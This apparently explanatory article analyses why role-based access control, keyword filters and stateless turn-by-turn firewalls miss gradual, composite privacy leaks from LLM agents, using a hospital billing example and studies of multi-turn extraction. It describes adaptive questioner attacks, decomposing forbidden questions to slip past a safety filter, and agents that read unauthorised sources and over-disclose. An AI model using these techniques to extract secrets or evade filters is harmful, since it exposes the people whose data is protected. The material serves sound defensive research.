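# Why role-based access control, keyword filters and turn-by-turn firewalls miss gradual leaks from LLM agents

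## Agents that hold private data, and the three usual controls

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that can hold a conversation, read records and use tools for someone. Such agents work as personal assistants, customer-service bots and clinical aides, and many of them handle medical files, calendars or payroll data that only some people may see. An agent can give away a secret without stating it, by answering a series of reasonable questions whose answers the person asking then puts together. Organisations usually guard against disclosure with role-based access control, keyword filters and firewalls that check one message at a time. Each of these controls can allow every answer in such a conversation and miss what the answers reveal together.

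### What enters the agent's context

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model using tools in a loop. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in these systems, describes the loop in more detail. The model reasons about a goal, picks an action such as a database query, reads the result, and repeats until it has finished the task. At each step, the model can draw only on its training and its context, the text it receives before it generates the next piece of output.

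An agent's context starts with its instructions. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) built a hospital agent whose instructions contained a task description, the patient's records, and privacy labels marking which items it could reveal. Other agents fetch records as they work. Anthropic describes agents that start with only file paths, stored queries or web links, and use tools to load the data behind them when they need it. This data enters the same context as the instructions.

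The agent also has the conversation history. A turn is one message to the agent and its reply, and the agent usually receives the earlier turns again each time it answers. Very long histories do not fit in the model's context, so developers have the model summarise the older part. The agent that Das and colleagues built kept the five latest exchanges word for word, with a summary of everything before them. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. This is a problem for privacy because the other party may still have a note of a medicine the agent mentioned early on, even though the agent's own context no longer includes it.

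Private data enters an agent's context because the agent is of little use without it. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes agents' real-world usefulness as limited by their ability to work with external systems and internal data. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of booking a trip, which can require an itinerary, payment details, a calendar and travelling companions' contact details. Similarly, a billing agent would struggle to justify charges without access to the patient's file.

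Agents also tend to collect more data than the task needs. Cheong and colleagues gave web agents forms with a field that the user's own documents could not fill. A person might well have left the field blank, but the agents tended to search other sources that they could open without being authorised to use them, and whatever they read stayed in the context. The forms then invited extra detail in ordinary, visible text, with no hidden instructions. Across three agent frameworks and six models, the rate of unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37%.

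### When a disclosure is improper

Much of the research on agent privacy draws on contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory that whether a disclosure is proper depends on its context. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five things that a complete rule about disclosure must specify: the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidence or a legal duty.

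A psychiatrist acts properly when she tells a patient's family doctor in confidence that the patient has depression, so that the doctor can avoid a bad combination of drugs. If the hospital's billing office gives the same diagnosis to an insurer's claims checker, who only needs to verify a bill, it breaks the norm that lets patients speak freely to psychiatrists. The patient and the information are the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have changed. We can judge both disclosures by those differences, without deciding whether depression is "private" in general.

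The recipient is the person or other agent that receives what the agent says, and a protected attribute is a fact that the agent must not reveal to that recipient. The diagnosis is a protected attribute when the recipient is the claims checker, but not when it is the family doctor. Privacy therefore allows some disclosure. An insurer has to learn something about a treatment before paying for it, and on Nissenbaum's account, a disclosure that follows the norms of its context involves no loss of privacy to trade against convenience.

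Nissenbaum's article also covers facts that are inferred rather than disclosed. In one of her examples, a medical insurer acquires a fitness-tracking company's data, including weight, step counts and cholesterol levels, and uses it to predict a customer's heart condition. Nissenbaum argues that the norms for information about heart disease still apply when someone infers the disease from body weight and habits. She rejects the usual commercial defence that a company may infer whatever it likes from data it lawfully holds, which would put the prediction under the same loose rules as step counts. She also allows that the raw data may deserve tighter rules because of what it reveals.

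That further step would cause problems in a hospital, because many prescriptions hint at a diagnosis and an agent that treated every hint as a secret would have trouble with billing. But her basic point is enough to make an inferred diagnosis a privacy matter, even where the insurer obtained every underlying fact with permission.

### Where the three controls sit

A fact passes from the hospital's records into the agent's context, then into a reply, and then to the recipient. The usual controls act at different points on this path.

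Role-based access control (RBAC) grants access to data according to the requester's role, and it acts before the data reaches the agent. A hospital might let the billing role open prescriptions and appointment lists but not psychiatrists' notes. Lahjouji and Colaco treat access control as the primary safeguard, because it limits exposure before anything can leak.

A keyword filter checks text, typically the agent's outgoing reply, and blocks or masks listed words, patterns such as policy numbers, and recognised types of personal data.

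A turn-by-turn firewall approves or blocks each message between the agent and the recipient individually. The firewall is often a language model, so it can respond to a message's meaning as well as its wording.

Checking items separately works well when an item is forbidden in itself. Cheong and colleagues tried a check that inspected every form field just before the agent submitted it and stripped out unauthorised content. It removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without further reducing the share of tasks the agents completed. The difficulty starts when each item is permitted on its own. In their usual form, all three controls are stateless, meaning their decisions do not depend on what the agent disclosed earlier. A stateful control records earlier turns and uses that record in its decisions.

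### The billing conversation

The following conversation is invented, but its setting is ordinary. Health-care providers already use AI-backed billing tools (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

A hospital's billing agent answers questions about one patient from an insurer's claims checker. The patient has depression, and the insurance covers both treatment and lost earnings. The hospital's rule allows the agent to disclose medication, appointment types and dates of absence from work, but not a mental health diagnosis.

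In the first turn, the checker asks what medication the patient takes, and the agent answers sertraline. The checker then asks what kind of appointments the hospital is charging for, and the agent says the patient attends weekly psychotherapy. Finally, the checker asks when the patient was away from work, and the agent gives dates that add up to six weeks' sick leave. The word "depression" never appears, and every reply complies with the rule.

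The setting is adapted from an insurance scenario in the benchmark by Das and colleagues, but the rules differ. In the benchmark, the agent may reveal the patient's current conditions, latest hospital visit, billing details and a few basics such as age and policy details, and must withhold everything else about the patient. The rule in the invented version treats each field separately, as a hospital's rule might, and does not account for what someone could infer from the fields together.

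Each of the agent's three answers is a fragment, a piece of information that the agent may disclose when it is judged alone. Sertraline is an antidepressant, but taking it does not establish the diagnosis, since a sample patient in the same benchmark takes it and has generalised anxiety disorder. Psychotherapy and sick leave also have many possible reasons. Together, the answers leave the checker with much less doubt about the diagnosis. This is a composite leak, in which several fragments together disclose a protected attribute. Incremental leakage is a composite leak that builds up over the turns of a conversation.

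Lahjouji and Colaco call the same thing "compositional leakage" and distinguish it from cases where a single response lets someone deduce a hidden fact. If sertraline alone revealed the diagnosis, the hospital could repair the rule by taking medication off the permitted list, but in a composite leak no single answer is responsible.

The pattern is older than language models. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest at a party says that the first person to confess to him had committed a murder. Another man greets the priest and says that he was the first to confess to him. A guest who hears both remarks can identify the murderer, although neither speaker has named him.

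### Explicit and implicit leaks

A leak is explicit when the agent states the protected attribute, and implicit when the agent never states it but the recipient can infer it with confidence. Das and colleagues make the same distinction. In their example of an implicit leak, which resembles the billing conversation, an agent mentions a prescription for sertraline and repeated psychotherapy sessions, from which a reader can conclude that the patient has depression.

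Explicit leaks are fairly easy to recognise, since someone who has the patient's file can compare it with the transcript. Implicit leaks are harder because one has to decide what counts as "confidence". Das and colleagues had a language model guess the diagnosis from the transcript, then guess again from each of twenty versions with a different piece missing. They counted a leak if the original guess matched the patient's file and enough of the repeated guesses agreed with it (90% in one setting).

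A confident wrong guess is therefore not a leak under this definition. For every patient in the test who had no mental health condition, the model wrongly concluded that they had one, based on general talk or its own probing. An insurer that acted on such a guess could still harm the patient, but the harm would come from a mistake, not from anything the agent revealed.

### Deliberate questioners and ordinary conversations

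Some recipients set out to extract the protected attribute. Das and colleagues used a second language model as such a questioner. It planned its questions, revised the plan after each reply, and kept the conversation plausibly about the claim. It often succeeded. When they paired the agent, which ran on an older open-weight model, with a partner that had no such aim, the agent typically finished its task within two to five turns and leaked nothing. This is somewhat reassuring about routine use, but they report the result among their tests for explicit leaks, so it is weak evidence about whether an honest claims checker could have inferred the attribute.

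Other evidence suggests that an agent can leak private data without anyone trying to extract it. Mireshghallah (2025), in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, recalls a live OpenAI demonstration in which the presenters gave ChatGPT the names and gifts for a Secret Santa exchange and asked it to write the email. That single message explicitly listed everyone's gift for all of them to read, and also told them to keep their gifts a surprise.

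*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) describes a slower drift. In its simulations, 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes, went through 80 sessions with a support agent that had no instruction to elicit personal information. When the agent could consult its memory of earlier sessions, 38% of its replies carried forward a personal detail from one of them, often by taking it for granted, and users confirmed the detail or let it pass. By the later sessions, the accumulated record revealed more about the users than the record of an agent without memory access. The study does not directly model a hospital talking to an insurer, because the information flows from the user into the record and the privacy loss comes when another party obtains that record, but it does show a conversation moving towards disclosure through ordinary helpfulness.

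The three questions in the billing conversation would read the same whether they came from someone trying to find out a diagnosis or from a clerk filling in a claims form. A control that screens for hostile questions would find none in the clerk's case, but the clerk would still get the same three answers.

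## How harmless answers add up to a secret

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much the claims checker learns from the three answers in the billing conversation. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

### The billing conversation in numbers

Suppose 10% of the patients whose bills the checker handles have depression. Before the first question, the checker's probability that this patient has depression is therefore 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each answer multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the answer is among patients with depression than among other patients. If 45% of patients with depression take sertraline and 5% of the others do, learning that this patient takes it multiplies the odds by 9, giving even odds, or a probability of 50%.

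| Answer | Patients with depression | Other patients | Likelihood ratio | Probability from this answer alone | Probability after this and earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline | 45% | 5% | 9 | 50% | 50% |
| Weekly psychotherapy | 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% | 80% |
| Six weeks' sick leave | 30% | 10% | 3 | 25% | 92% |

Of 20,000 patients, 2,000 have depression and 18,000 do not. In each group, 900 take sertraline. Of those, 360 with depression and 90 without also receive psychotherapy. Adding sick leave reduces these counts to 108 and 9. So 117 patients fit all three answers, and 108 of them, or 92%, have depression.

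Suppose a turn-by-turn firewall blocks any answer that would raise the probability of a protected attribute above 60%. Because it judges each answer separately, it starts from 10% every time. It calculates probabilities of 50%, 31% and 25% for the three answers and lets them all through. A control that carried the odds forward would reach 80% at the second answer and could block it.

The order of the questions changes which answer crosses the limit. If the checker asks about sick leave first, then appointments, then medication, the running probability goes from 25% to 57% to 92%, and the medication answer is now the one that crosses the limit.

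Checking how much each message changes the probability, instead of checking its level, does not help either. Das and colleagues count their questioner as successful when its belief has risen enough since the start of the conversation. Each of the three answers on its own raises the checker's probability by 40, 21 and 15 percentage points respectively, so a limit of 50 points per message would allow them all, although together they raise it by 82 points.

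### When the answers overlap

Multiplying the ratios is only correct if the answers are conditionally independent. This means that among patients with depression, those who take sertraline are as likely to attend psychotherapy as those who don't, and that the same holds among patients without depression. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls this a strong assumption when doctors combine the results of two tests. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* (Salinas and Stanford, 2024) explains that without this assumption, there is no general way to avoid measuring how often the answers occur together.

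The assumption probably fails in the billing conversation, because doctors also treat anxiety with both sertraline and psychotherapy. Suppose that 40% of the sertraline patients without depression attend weekly psychotherapy, the same share as among those with depression. Psychotherapy then adds no evidence of depression beyond what the drug already gives. All three answers together fit 108 patients with depression and 36 without, so the probability of depression is 75%. The overlap makes the leak smaller, but the probability is still well over the limit.

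Dependence can also strengthen a leak. If doctors hardly ever combine sertraline with psychotherapy except for depression, so that only 18 of the 900 sertraline patients without depression receive both, the first two answers alone imply a 95% probability of depression.

*Honey authenticity*, an article on forensic reports about food, describes counting only one of several findings that may overlap as a cautious approach. This is sensible for an expert who must not overstate the evidence, but it is dangerous for a privacy control, because underestimating what the recipient can infer means missing the leak.

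### The chain rule

Information theory extends this reasoning to any secret and any number of answers. The entropy of a secret S, H(S), measures in bits how uncertain someone is about it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a diagnosis with a 10% probability has about 0.47 bits. The mutual information I(S; R) between the secret and an answer R is how much the answer reduces that entropy, averaged over the answers the agent might give.

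For a sequence of answers R₁ to Rₙ, the total follows the chain rule, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* states as a general theorem:

I(S; R₁, …, Rₙ) = I(S; R₁) + I(S; R₂ | R₁) + … + I(S; Rₙ | R₁, …, Rₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each term is the uncertainty just before an answer minus the uncertainty just after it. When we add the terms, the intermediate uncertainties cancel, leaving the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end.

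A stateless control can only limit I(S; Rᵢ), the information that an answer gives about the secret on its own. By the chain rule, the total leak is the sum of the terms I(S; Rᵢ | R₁, …, Rᵢ₋₁), the information that each answer adds to the earlier ones. This can be smaller or larger than I(S; Rᵢ). Using the figures in the table and assuming the answers are conditionally independent given S, the three answers carry 0.079, 0.038 and 0.019 bits separately, a sum of 0.137. In sequence they contribute 0.079, 0.031 and 0.014 bits, a total of 0.124, because each later answer partly repeats what the checker could already guess.

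These totals look small next to 92% because mutual information is an average over all patients, most of whom do not take sertraline, attend psychotherapy or go on long sick leave. The three answers remove only about a quarter of the uncertainty on average, but they remove most of the doubt about a patient who fits all three. A hospital that based its limit on the average could expose the patients it most needed to protect while believing they were safe.

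At the other extreme, two answers that reveal nothing separately can reveal the whole secret when combined. For example, a hospital might have a north and a south clinic, with patients split evenly between them regardless of diagnosis. The north clinic sees patients with depression in the morning and everyone else in the afternoon, and the south clinic does the reverse. Knowing only a patient's clinic, or only the time of the appointment, leaves the probability of depression at 10%, because patients with depression make up the same share of each group. Knowing both reveals whether the patient has depression.

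The lecture notes *Information Theory* (Bun, 2019) give an abstract example with three random bits, R₁, R₂ and a secret S, any two of which determine the third. R₁ and R₂ each carry no information about S on their own, but together they carry one full bit, which is the whole secret. In terms of the chain rule, I(S; R₁) and I(S; R₂) are both zero, but I(S; R₂ | R₁) is one bit.

A stricter limit would not fix this. Even a firewall that blocked every message carrying any information about the diagnosis would let both clinic answers through.

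### A formal condition for the failure

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls the general problem "conversational risk accumulation" and defines it by three conditions. First, the conversation as a whole violates a policy. Second, every turn, scored alone, stays below the single-turn threshold (g(tᵢ) < τ for all i). Third, some scoring function G that also takes the earlier turns as input reaches its own threshold θ at some point in the conversation.

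The billing conversation meets all three conditions. It violates the hospital's policy against disclosing a mental health diagnosis. The highest score for a single turn is 50%, below the limit of 60%, and the running score reaches 92%. Mishra and colleagues use the same definition for other failures, such as dangerous instructions requested in pieces. They call the privacy version "aggregation leakage" and have built a detector and a benchmark for the wider class of failures.

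Whether a conversation meets the definition depends on the turn threshold. If the hospital lowered its limit to 45%, the firewall would block the sertraline answer, and this conversation would no longer meet the definition. But the firewall would also block that answer for everyone who needed it to settle a pharmacy bill. The condition on G is also too weak, because a function that flagged every conversation would satisfy it. A useful version must also require that G not flag harmless conversations.

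### Why a stateless control must either leak or refuse

The examples so far don't rule out a better stateless control. However, a short proof shows that if each fragment has some legitimate use, no stateless control can prevent the leak without blocking that use.

Suppose the fragments f₁ to fₙ together disclose a protected attribute. A stateless control is a function C that takes one message, plus fixed facts such as the recipient's role, and returns "allow" or "block". Suppose also that for each fragment fᵢ there is a legitimate conversation in which the agent has to provide it to a recipient in the same role.

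If the control allows all of those legitimate conversations, then C(fᵢ) is "allow" for every i. In the leaking conversation, the control receives the same fragments one at a time. Its decision depends only on the current fragment, so it allows each one and the whole sequence passes. A control that stops the sequence must block at least one fragment, and it will then also block that fragment in the legitimate conversation.

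In the hospital, a checker settling a pharmacy claim needs the name of the drug, one reviewing therapy fees needs the type of appointment, and one calculating lost earnings needs the dates of absence. A firewall that serves all three must allow the billing conversation. A more capable language model behind the firewall would not help, because the limitation is in its input.

The proof assumes that the legitimate and the leaking conversation give the control the same input. A hospital could break this assumption by adding to the input, for instance by attaching a claim type to every request and releasing drug names only for pharmacy claims. This works without memory, but it fails when one checker handles all three claims or when several checkers share notes. A turn-by-turn firewall might also catch the leak if the agent repeats earlier facts in its latest reply, since the combination then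 appears in a single message.

The proof also assumes that the legitimate conversation needs the exact fragment. Perhaps the insurer can pay for "a covered prescription" without the drug's name, or for "six outpatient sessions" without the type of therapy. If so, the hospital can take the precise answers off the permitted list without losing much, and the proof no longer applies. This is probably the most practical option for an organisation that has to rely on stateless controls. Some work does require the exact answer, though. For example, a claims checker needs a drug's name to verify that it is covered.

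Finally, the control in the proof always makes the same decision for the same message. One that decided at random would stop some leaks, but to let through only 5% of three-fragment leaks, it would have to block each fragment about 63% of the time, including in legitimate conversations. If it chose again at random each time, a recipient who asked every question three times would still collect all three answers in about 42% of cases.

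### What it costs to limit inference

The proof shows that a stateless control must refuse some legitimate requests, but not how many. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) study how much legitimate use is lost when a control guards dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, and they draw an explicit parallel with privacy.

They distinguish two kinds of adversary. A "security adversary" tries to make a model produce a forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" tries to become more confident of a forbidden conclusion, and may do so using only acceptable outputs. A claims checker who wants the diagnosis is an inferential adversary, but a firewall that looks for a stated diagnosis defends against security adversaries.

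Their measure of success multiplies the adversary's final probability for the correct answer by the logarithm of how much that probability has grown:

leakage = p(after) × log [p(after) / p(before)]

The logarithm alone would give a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same score as a rise from 10% to 90%, although only the second leaves the adversary close to certain. Multiplying by the final probability corrects this. With logarithms to base 2, the three billing answers score 1.16, 0.50 and 0.33 separately, for a total of 1.99, while the whole conversation scores 2.96. On this measure, adding up separate scores understates the leak even when the answers are conditionally independent.

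Glukhov and colleagues also tested the idea. A small language model broke forbidden multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry into innocent-looking ones and put them to a larger model, while a safety filter checked both the questions and the replies. The small model then used the replies to answer the original question. On average, this method leaked more information than a standard method for forcing a forbidden reply in all four pairings of model and subject, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The filter also flagged it less often. With one of the small models, the filter flagged an average of 0.03 messages per biology attempt, which typically had six exchanges. The small models were weak by current standards, but a stronger filter of the same kind would still have the limitation described in the proof.

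As a defence, they propose limiting the expected leakage over a whole series of messages, even for the worst choice of questions. For a mechanism that keeps no history, they prove that the leakage over k messages is at most k times the limit per message, plus a term for how far the answers depend on one another. If that term is zero, ten messages can leak up to ten times the limit for one. In the example of the two clinics, the limit per message is zero, so the entire leak comes from the dependence between the answers.

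One mechanism meets the leakage limit by returning the real answer with a fixed probability and an empty reply otherwise. The probability is the permitted leakage divided by the leakage from the most revealing question. If that question leaks ten times the permitted amount, the mechanism answers one question in ten, and its usefulness also falls to a tenth. To keep the same total over ten messages, again assuming no dependence between them, it could answer only one in a hundred, which is too few for a hospital to use it as a billing agent.

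This blunt mechanism exaggerates the problem, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a bound for every mechanism that meets the limit. Roughly, an honest user can learn at most the permitted leakage, plus whatever part of the user's question the secret does not settle, plus anything that makes an adversary more confident of a harmless conclusion. Honest users therefore lose more information on some questions than on others. An agent can disclose the total on a bill almost freely because it has little to do with the diagnosis. But the name of an antidepressant is closely linked to the diagnosis, so an agent under a limit tight enough to protect the patient will sometimes withhold the name from a clerk who needs it.

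### What memory changes

The proof doesn't apply to a control with memory, because its input includes the earlier turns. Such a control can release the drug's name in a pharmacy conversation and the appointment type in a therapy conversation, but refuse the second fact to someone who already has the first. It then refuses requests in conversations where the answers are adding up to a secret, instead of refusing everyone who asks about medication.

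A control that remembers earlier answers cannot help when a single legitimate task needs all the fragments. A checker who has to verify the prescription, the therapy and the lost earnings on one claim will still end up 92% sure of the diagnosis. The hospital's rule then contradicts itself, and someone has to decide whether this checker may learn the diagnosis or must do without one of the facts.

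Refusals can also leak information. Suppose the control has released the drug's name and now refuses to discuss appointments only if the true answer is psychotherapy, because any other answer would keep the probability below 60%. A checker who understands the rule can infer "psychotherapy" from the refusal and reach 80% anyway. To prevent this, the control has to decide whether to refuse based only on the question and the earlier answers, without using the true answer. It will then refuse some questions whose answers would have been harmless.

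A record of the conversation also does little to help a model that cannot reason from it. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, split facts among several agents so that none of them held enough to reveal a secret, and gave a questioner a correct plan for combining the facts. The agents had instructions about which combinations were sensitive. With a history of past queries added, GPT-5 agents protected 92% of secrets, up from 76%, and harmless requests succeeded about as often as before. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the share protected rose from 34% to 39%, and for the smaller Qwen3-32B it fell from 36% to 30%. These two weaker models protected 97% and 89% of secrets when they also had to estimate what the questioner already knew, but harmless requests then succeeded only 53% and 57% of the time.

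The hardest part of the problem is what the questioner already knows. Patil and colleagues define the secret as something the questioner works out from the agents' answers and its own background knowledge, but a control can only record the answers. If the claims checker has heard from a colleague that the patient attends psychotherapy, the control's record after the first question shows 50% while the checker is at 80%. The same happens if the checker learned it from another agent, or in an earlier conversation that the control did not record.

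*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that no useful system can entirely remove the risk that its answers, combined with what someone already knows, will reveal a secret. In the paper's illustration, a person's exact height is secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can now work out her height, although that fact alone reveals little. The proof generalises this example by using something useful that the system discloses as a key to encrypt the secret. Someone who holds the encrypted secret learns nothing from it until the system discloses the key.

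Dwork and Naor concede that such a person is "arguably contrived", and they do not conclude that limiting disclosure is pointless. But their result means that any guarantee about a control with memory depends on an assumption about what the recipient already knew. A cautious hospital could assume more knowledge by starting the calculation at 30% instead of 10%. The sertraline answer alone would then raise the probability to 79%, so the control would have to refuse it in the first turn, even to the clerk with a pharmacy claim.

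Dwork and Naor recommend differential privacy for databases. It adds enough noise to published statistics that no single person's data makes much difference to them. That suits a table of average heights but not a billing agent, whose answers are only useful if they depend on one patient's data.

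## What experiments show about leakage over many turns

Agents that resist isolated requests for a secret often reveal it over a longer conversation. Most of the apparent conflict between experiments over whether leakage keeps growing with conversation length comes from differences in what the researchers counted and how the questioner behaved. Most researchers counted only secrets that the agent stated outright, so there is less direct evidence about composite leaks than the headline figures suggest.

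### What an adaptive questioner gains

Das and colleagues tested the hospital agent described earlier against a determined questioner. They also built and tested an agent that arranges a job interview for its user and may reveal only the free slots in the user's calendar. Each scenario used the records of 20 invented people. The questioner had up to 100 turns per person to find out one protected attribute, such as a patient's family medical history or the user's other job interviews.

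A third language model acted as auditor and was given the attribute's true value. After each turn, it scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for how clearly the agent had revealed that value, and it recorded a leak at 9 or above. Human annotators who checked the auditor found no false alarms and only two missed leaks.

One version of the questioner planned several steps ahead and worked through them, while the other chose only its next move after each reply. For comparison, Das and colleagues ran two attacks from earlier research, one that sent up to 100 separate messages without remembering the replies and one that held a conversation. The table shows the share of people whose protected attribute each method obtained.

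| Questioner | Family medical history | Other job interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Separate messages (earlier research) | 15% | 0% |
| Conversation (earlier research) | 55% | 0% |
| Planning several steps | 65% | 55% |
| Choosing one move at a time | 75% | 55% |

Sending separate messages also allowed 100 tries per person, so the number of attempts cannot explain the gap between 15% and 75%. The main difference is that the more successful questioners could use each reply to choose the next question. With only 20 patients, the gap between 55% and 75% could easily be due to chance. The interview scenario is better evidence for the new questioners, because both earlier attacks failed there every time. For a third target, confidential meetings in the calendar, the paper's counts are inconsistent, but they give a success rate between 25% and 45% for the new questioners and zero for the earlier attacks.

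Stronger models were also better at extracting information. Against the same hospital agent, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters obtained the family history of 55% of patients, and the 70-billion version obtained it for 90%. The 32-billion model used in the main tests, which belongs to a different family, obtained it for 65%. A hospital that audits its agent with a weak model may therefore underestimate how much a stronger one could extract. All of these models, including the one behind the agent, are well behind current ones, so the percentages don't predict how much a system deployed today would leak.

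These figures are for explicit leaks. In one published transcript, the agent refuses a question about the family's part in the patient's care, then answers a more general question about health in the family by stating that the mother has heart disease and the father has hearing loss. That single reply disclosed the information, so a firewall that compared it with the hospital's rule could have blocked it. The 75% therefore measures how unreliable the agent's own judgement was over a long conversation, not how often fragments get past a separate control.

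The audit does not test enforced access control either. The patient's whole file was in the agent's context, protected only by a strict instruction to put withholding private information ahead of being helpful. Das and colleagues chose this instruction because it had performed well against the separate messages, but nothing outside the model enforced it. If role-based access control had kept the family history out of the context, the agent could not have revealed it, however long the conversation lasted.

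### Stated secrets and inferred ones

To look for implicit leaks, Das and colleagues had the questioner try to infer each patient's mental health condition using the repeated-guessing procedure described earlier. The planning questioner identified the correct condition for 70% of the 20 patients, and the one that chose one move at a time did so for 60%.

These are the audit's closest figures to a rate of composite leaks, but they also include other kinds of leak. The questioner could succeed because the agent named the condition, and in at least one conversation the questioner guessed it from a single fact, a prescription for sertraline. Das and colleagues used a language model to label the questioners' tactics in their tests. Few of the labels were for gathering indirect evidence bit by bit, while 40% to 50% were for pointed questioning.

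The wrong guesses make the 70% harder to interpret. The questioner diagnosed a condition in every patient who had none, and it also misdiagnosed a patient with adjustment disorder. It first reached the right answer for that patient with 90% agreement between its repeated guesses, then switched to depression with full agreement after a general discussion of depression, so more agreement did not mean a better guess.

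The auditor could identify the correct guesses because it had the patient's file. A claims checker without the file could not tell which confident guesses to trust. Some correct guesses may also have been luck, since a model that guesses depression whenever it comes up in conversation will be right about the patients who have it. Running the same guessing procedure against an agent with no patient file would show how many correct guesses to expect by luck.

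A much larger test found no composite leaks. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) studied teams of agents in 485 corporate, financial, medical and legal scenarios. They looked for protected values that someone could reconstruct from material that never stated them, whether from one channel, from two channels together, or by combining what two agents had seen. A language model flagged 550 possible reconstructions across 179,098 cases, but they checked each one by hand and rejected them all.

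This is some evidence that composite leaks do not arise by accident in every kind of work. But inference was unlikely to succeed in this test. Nobody steered the agents towards complementary facts, and each case combined at most two sources. The protected values also included account numbers and dates of birth, which can rarely be inferred from context. In the experiment by Patil and colleagues, where the scattered facts did determine the secret, two of the three models revealed most of the secrets under their basic instructions.

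The risk therefore depends heavily on what the records contain. Someone can often infer a diagnosis from a prescription and a type of appointment, but not an account number from a customer's other details. So a hospital can expect more composite leaks than a company whose main secrets are identifiers, even if both use the same agent.

Whether a test detects a leak also depends on how it scores guesses. In *Say Something Else* (2026), an adversary reads the conversation and guesses each private attribute, and a judge marks the guess as exactly right, right in category, or wrong. The category score is important for the hospital, whose rule forbids disclosing any mental health diagnosis. A checker who concludes that the patient has "some psychiatric condition" has learned what the rule was meant to protect, but a test that accepted only "depression" would record no leak. *Say Something Else*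 also directly measures what an extra turn reveals by subtracting the share of exact guesses after a single message from the share after a follow-up.

### When in the conversation leaks occur

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest claim that leakage grows as conversations get longer. In the study, two agents carried out an ordinary task together, such as one user's agent writing to a landlord, and neither tried to extract information. Each agent could read only its own user's memories. The study used 49 tasks and ten invented users, with an average of 147 personal attributes each. Pairing every user with each of the other nine for every task gave 4,410 combinations of sender, receiver and task.

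For each task, GPT-5 judged which attributes would be improper to share. The leakage rate was the percentage of those attributes that the agents stated in full at any point in the conversation. Without any privacy instruction, Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked about 1.6% of them in one-turn conversations and about 5% in six-turn conversations. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 0.55% to 0.77%, while the larger Qwen3-8B's stayed at about 2.4%. The paper's table gives rates ten times as large, but its text and other results support the smaller figures. According to the text, both Qwen models leaked more in longer conversations, but the table shows an increase only for the smaller one.

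A longer conversation made a large difference to one model, a small difference to another and none to the third. An instruction to respect contextual integrity also reduced the effect in the most affected model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. With that instruction, its leakage rate rose by about half in the longer conversation, from 1.9% to 2.8%.

Within the six-turn conversations, however, the leakage rate for almost every model was highest in the first or second turn and then fell. Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked about 4.6% of the improper attributes in its second turn and 1.3% in its sixth. The per-turn rates add up to more than the total for the conversation, presumably because they include attributes the agent repeats from earlier turns.

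Total leakage can rise while the rate per turn falls, because an agent cannot take back what it has disclosed, and any turn that reveals something new adds to the total.

Ogundoyin and Ikram found that leaks were even more concentrated at the start of conversations. They followed one protected value per conversation through 970 conversations of up to 20 turns. A script set the type of each turn after the opening task. The agents disclosed the value in 339 conversations, and in 211 of those (62.2%) they first did so in the second or third turn. The researchers conclude that there was "no evidence of sustained accumulation", but dividing their counts by the number of turns gives a fuller picture.

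| Turns | Conversations with a first disclosure | Average per turn | Share of all conversations with a disclosure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 2.0% |
| 2–3 | 211 | 105.5 | 23.7% |
| 4–5 | 13 | 6.5 | 25.1% |
| 6–10 | 30 | 6.0 | 28.1% |
| 11–20 | 66 | 6.6 | 34.9% |

The number of conversations that leak for the first time drops sharply after the third turn, then stays at six or seven per turn until the end. The paper's conclusion is right in that leakage does not speed up. But about a third of the conversations that leaked first did so after turn 3, so a hospital that monitored only the first three turns would miss them. The method also makes a drop likely, because each conversation is counted only once, at its first disclosure, and those most prone to leak are counted early.

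The script may explain part of the early peak. The agent disclosed the protected value in 574 of the 2,212 turns where it was asked to confirm something (25.9%), compared with between 0.9% and 2.7% for the other types of turn. (The paper's text calls the 2,212 "disclosing turns", but its table shows that they are all the confirmation turns.) About 85% of first disclosures came in reply to a request for confirmation, so the timing of the leaks depends a good deal on where those requests fell in the script.

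Das and colleagues, by contrast, report that the likelihood of a leak peaked after 10 to 20 turns when the planning questioner was after confidential meetings. Their measure needs some care. They took the share of conversations that had leaked by turn t, written Pₜ, and calculated the constant chance per turn that would have produced it:

γₜ = 1 − (1 − Pₜ)^(1/t)

If 9 of 20 conversations have leaked by turn 20, γ₂₀ is about 2.9%. If no more leak by turn 100, γ₁₀₀ is about 0.6%. The measure averages over all turns so far, so it falls when no new leaks occur and does not give the risk at any particular turn.

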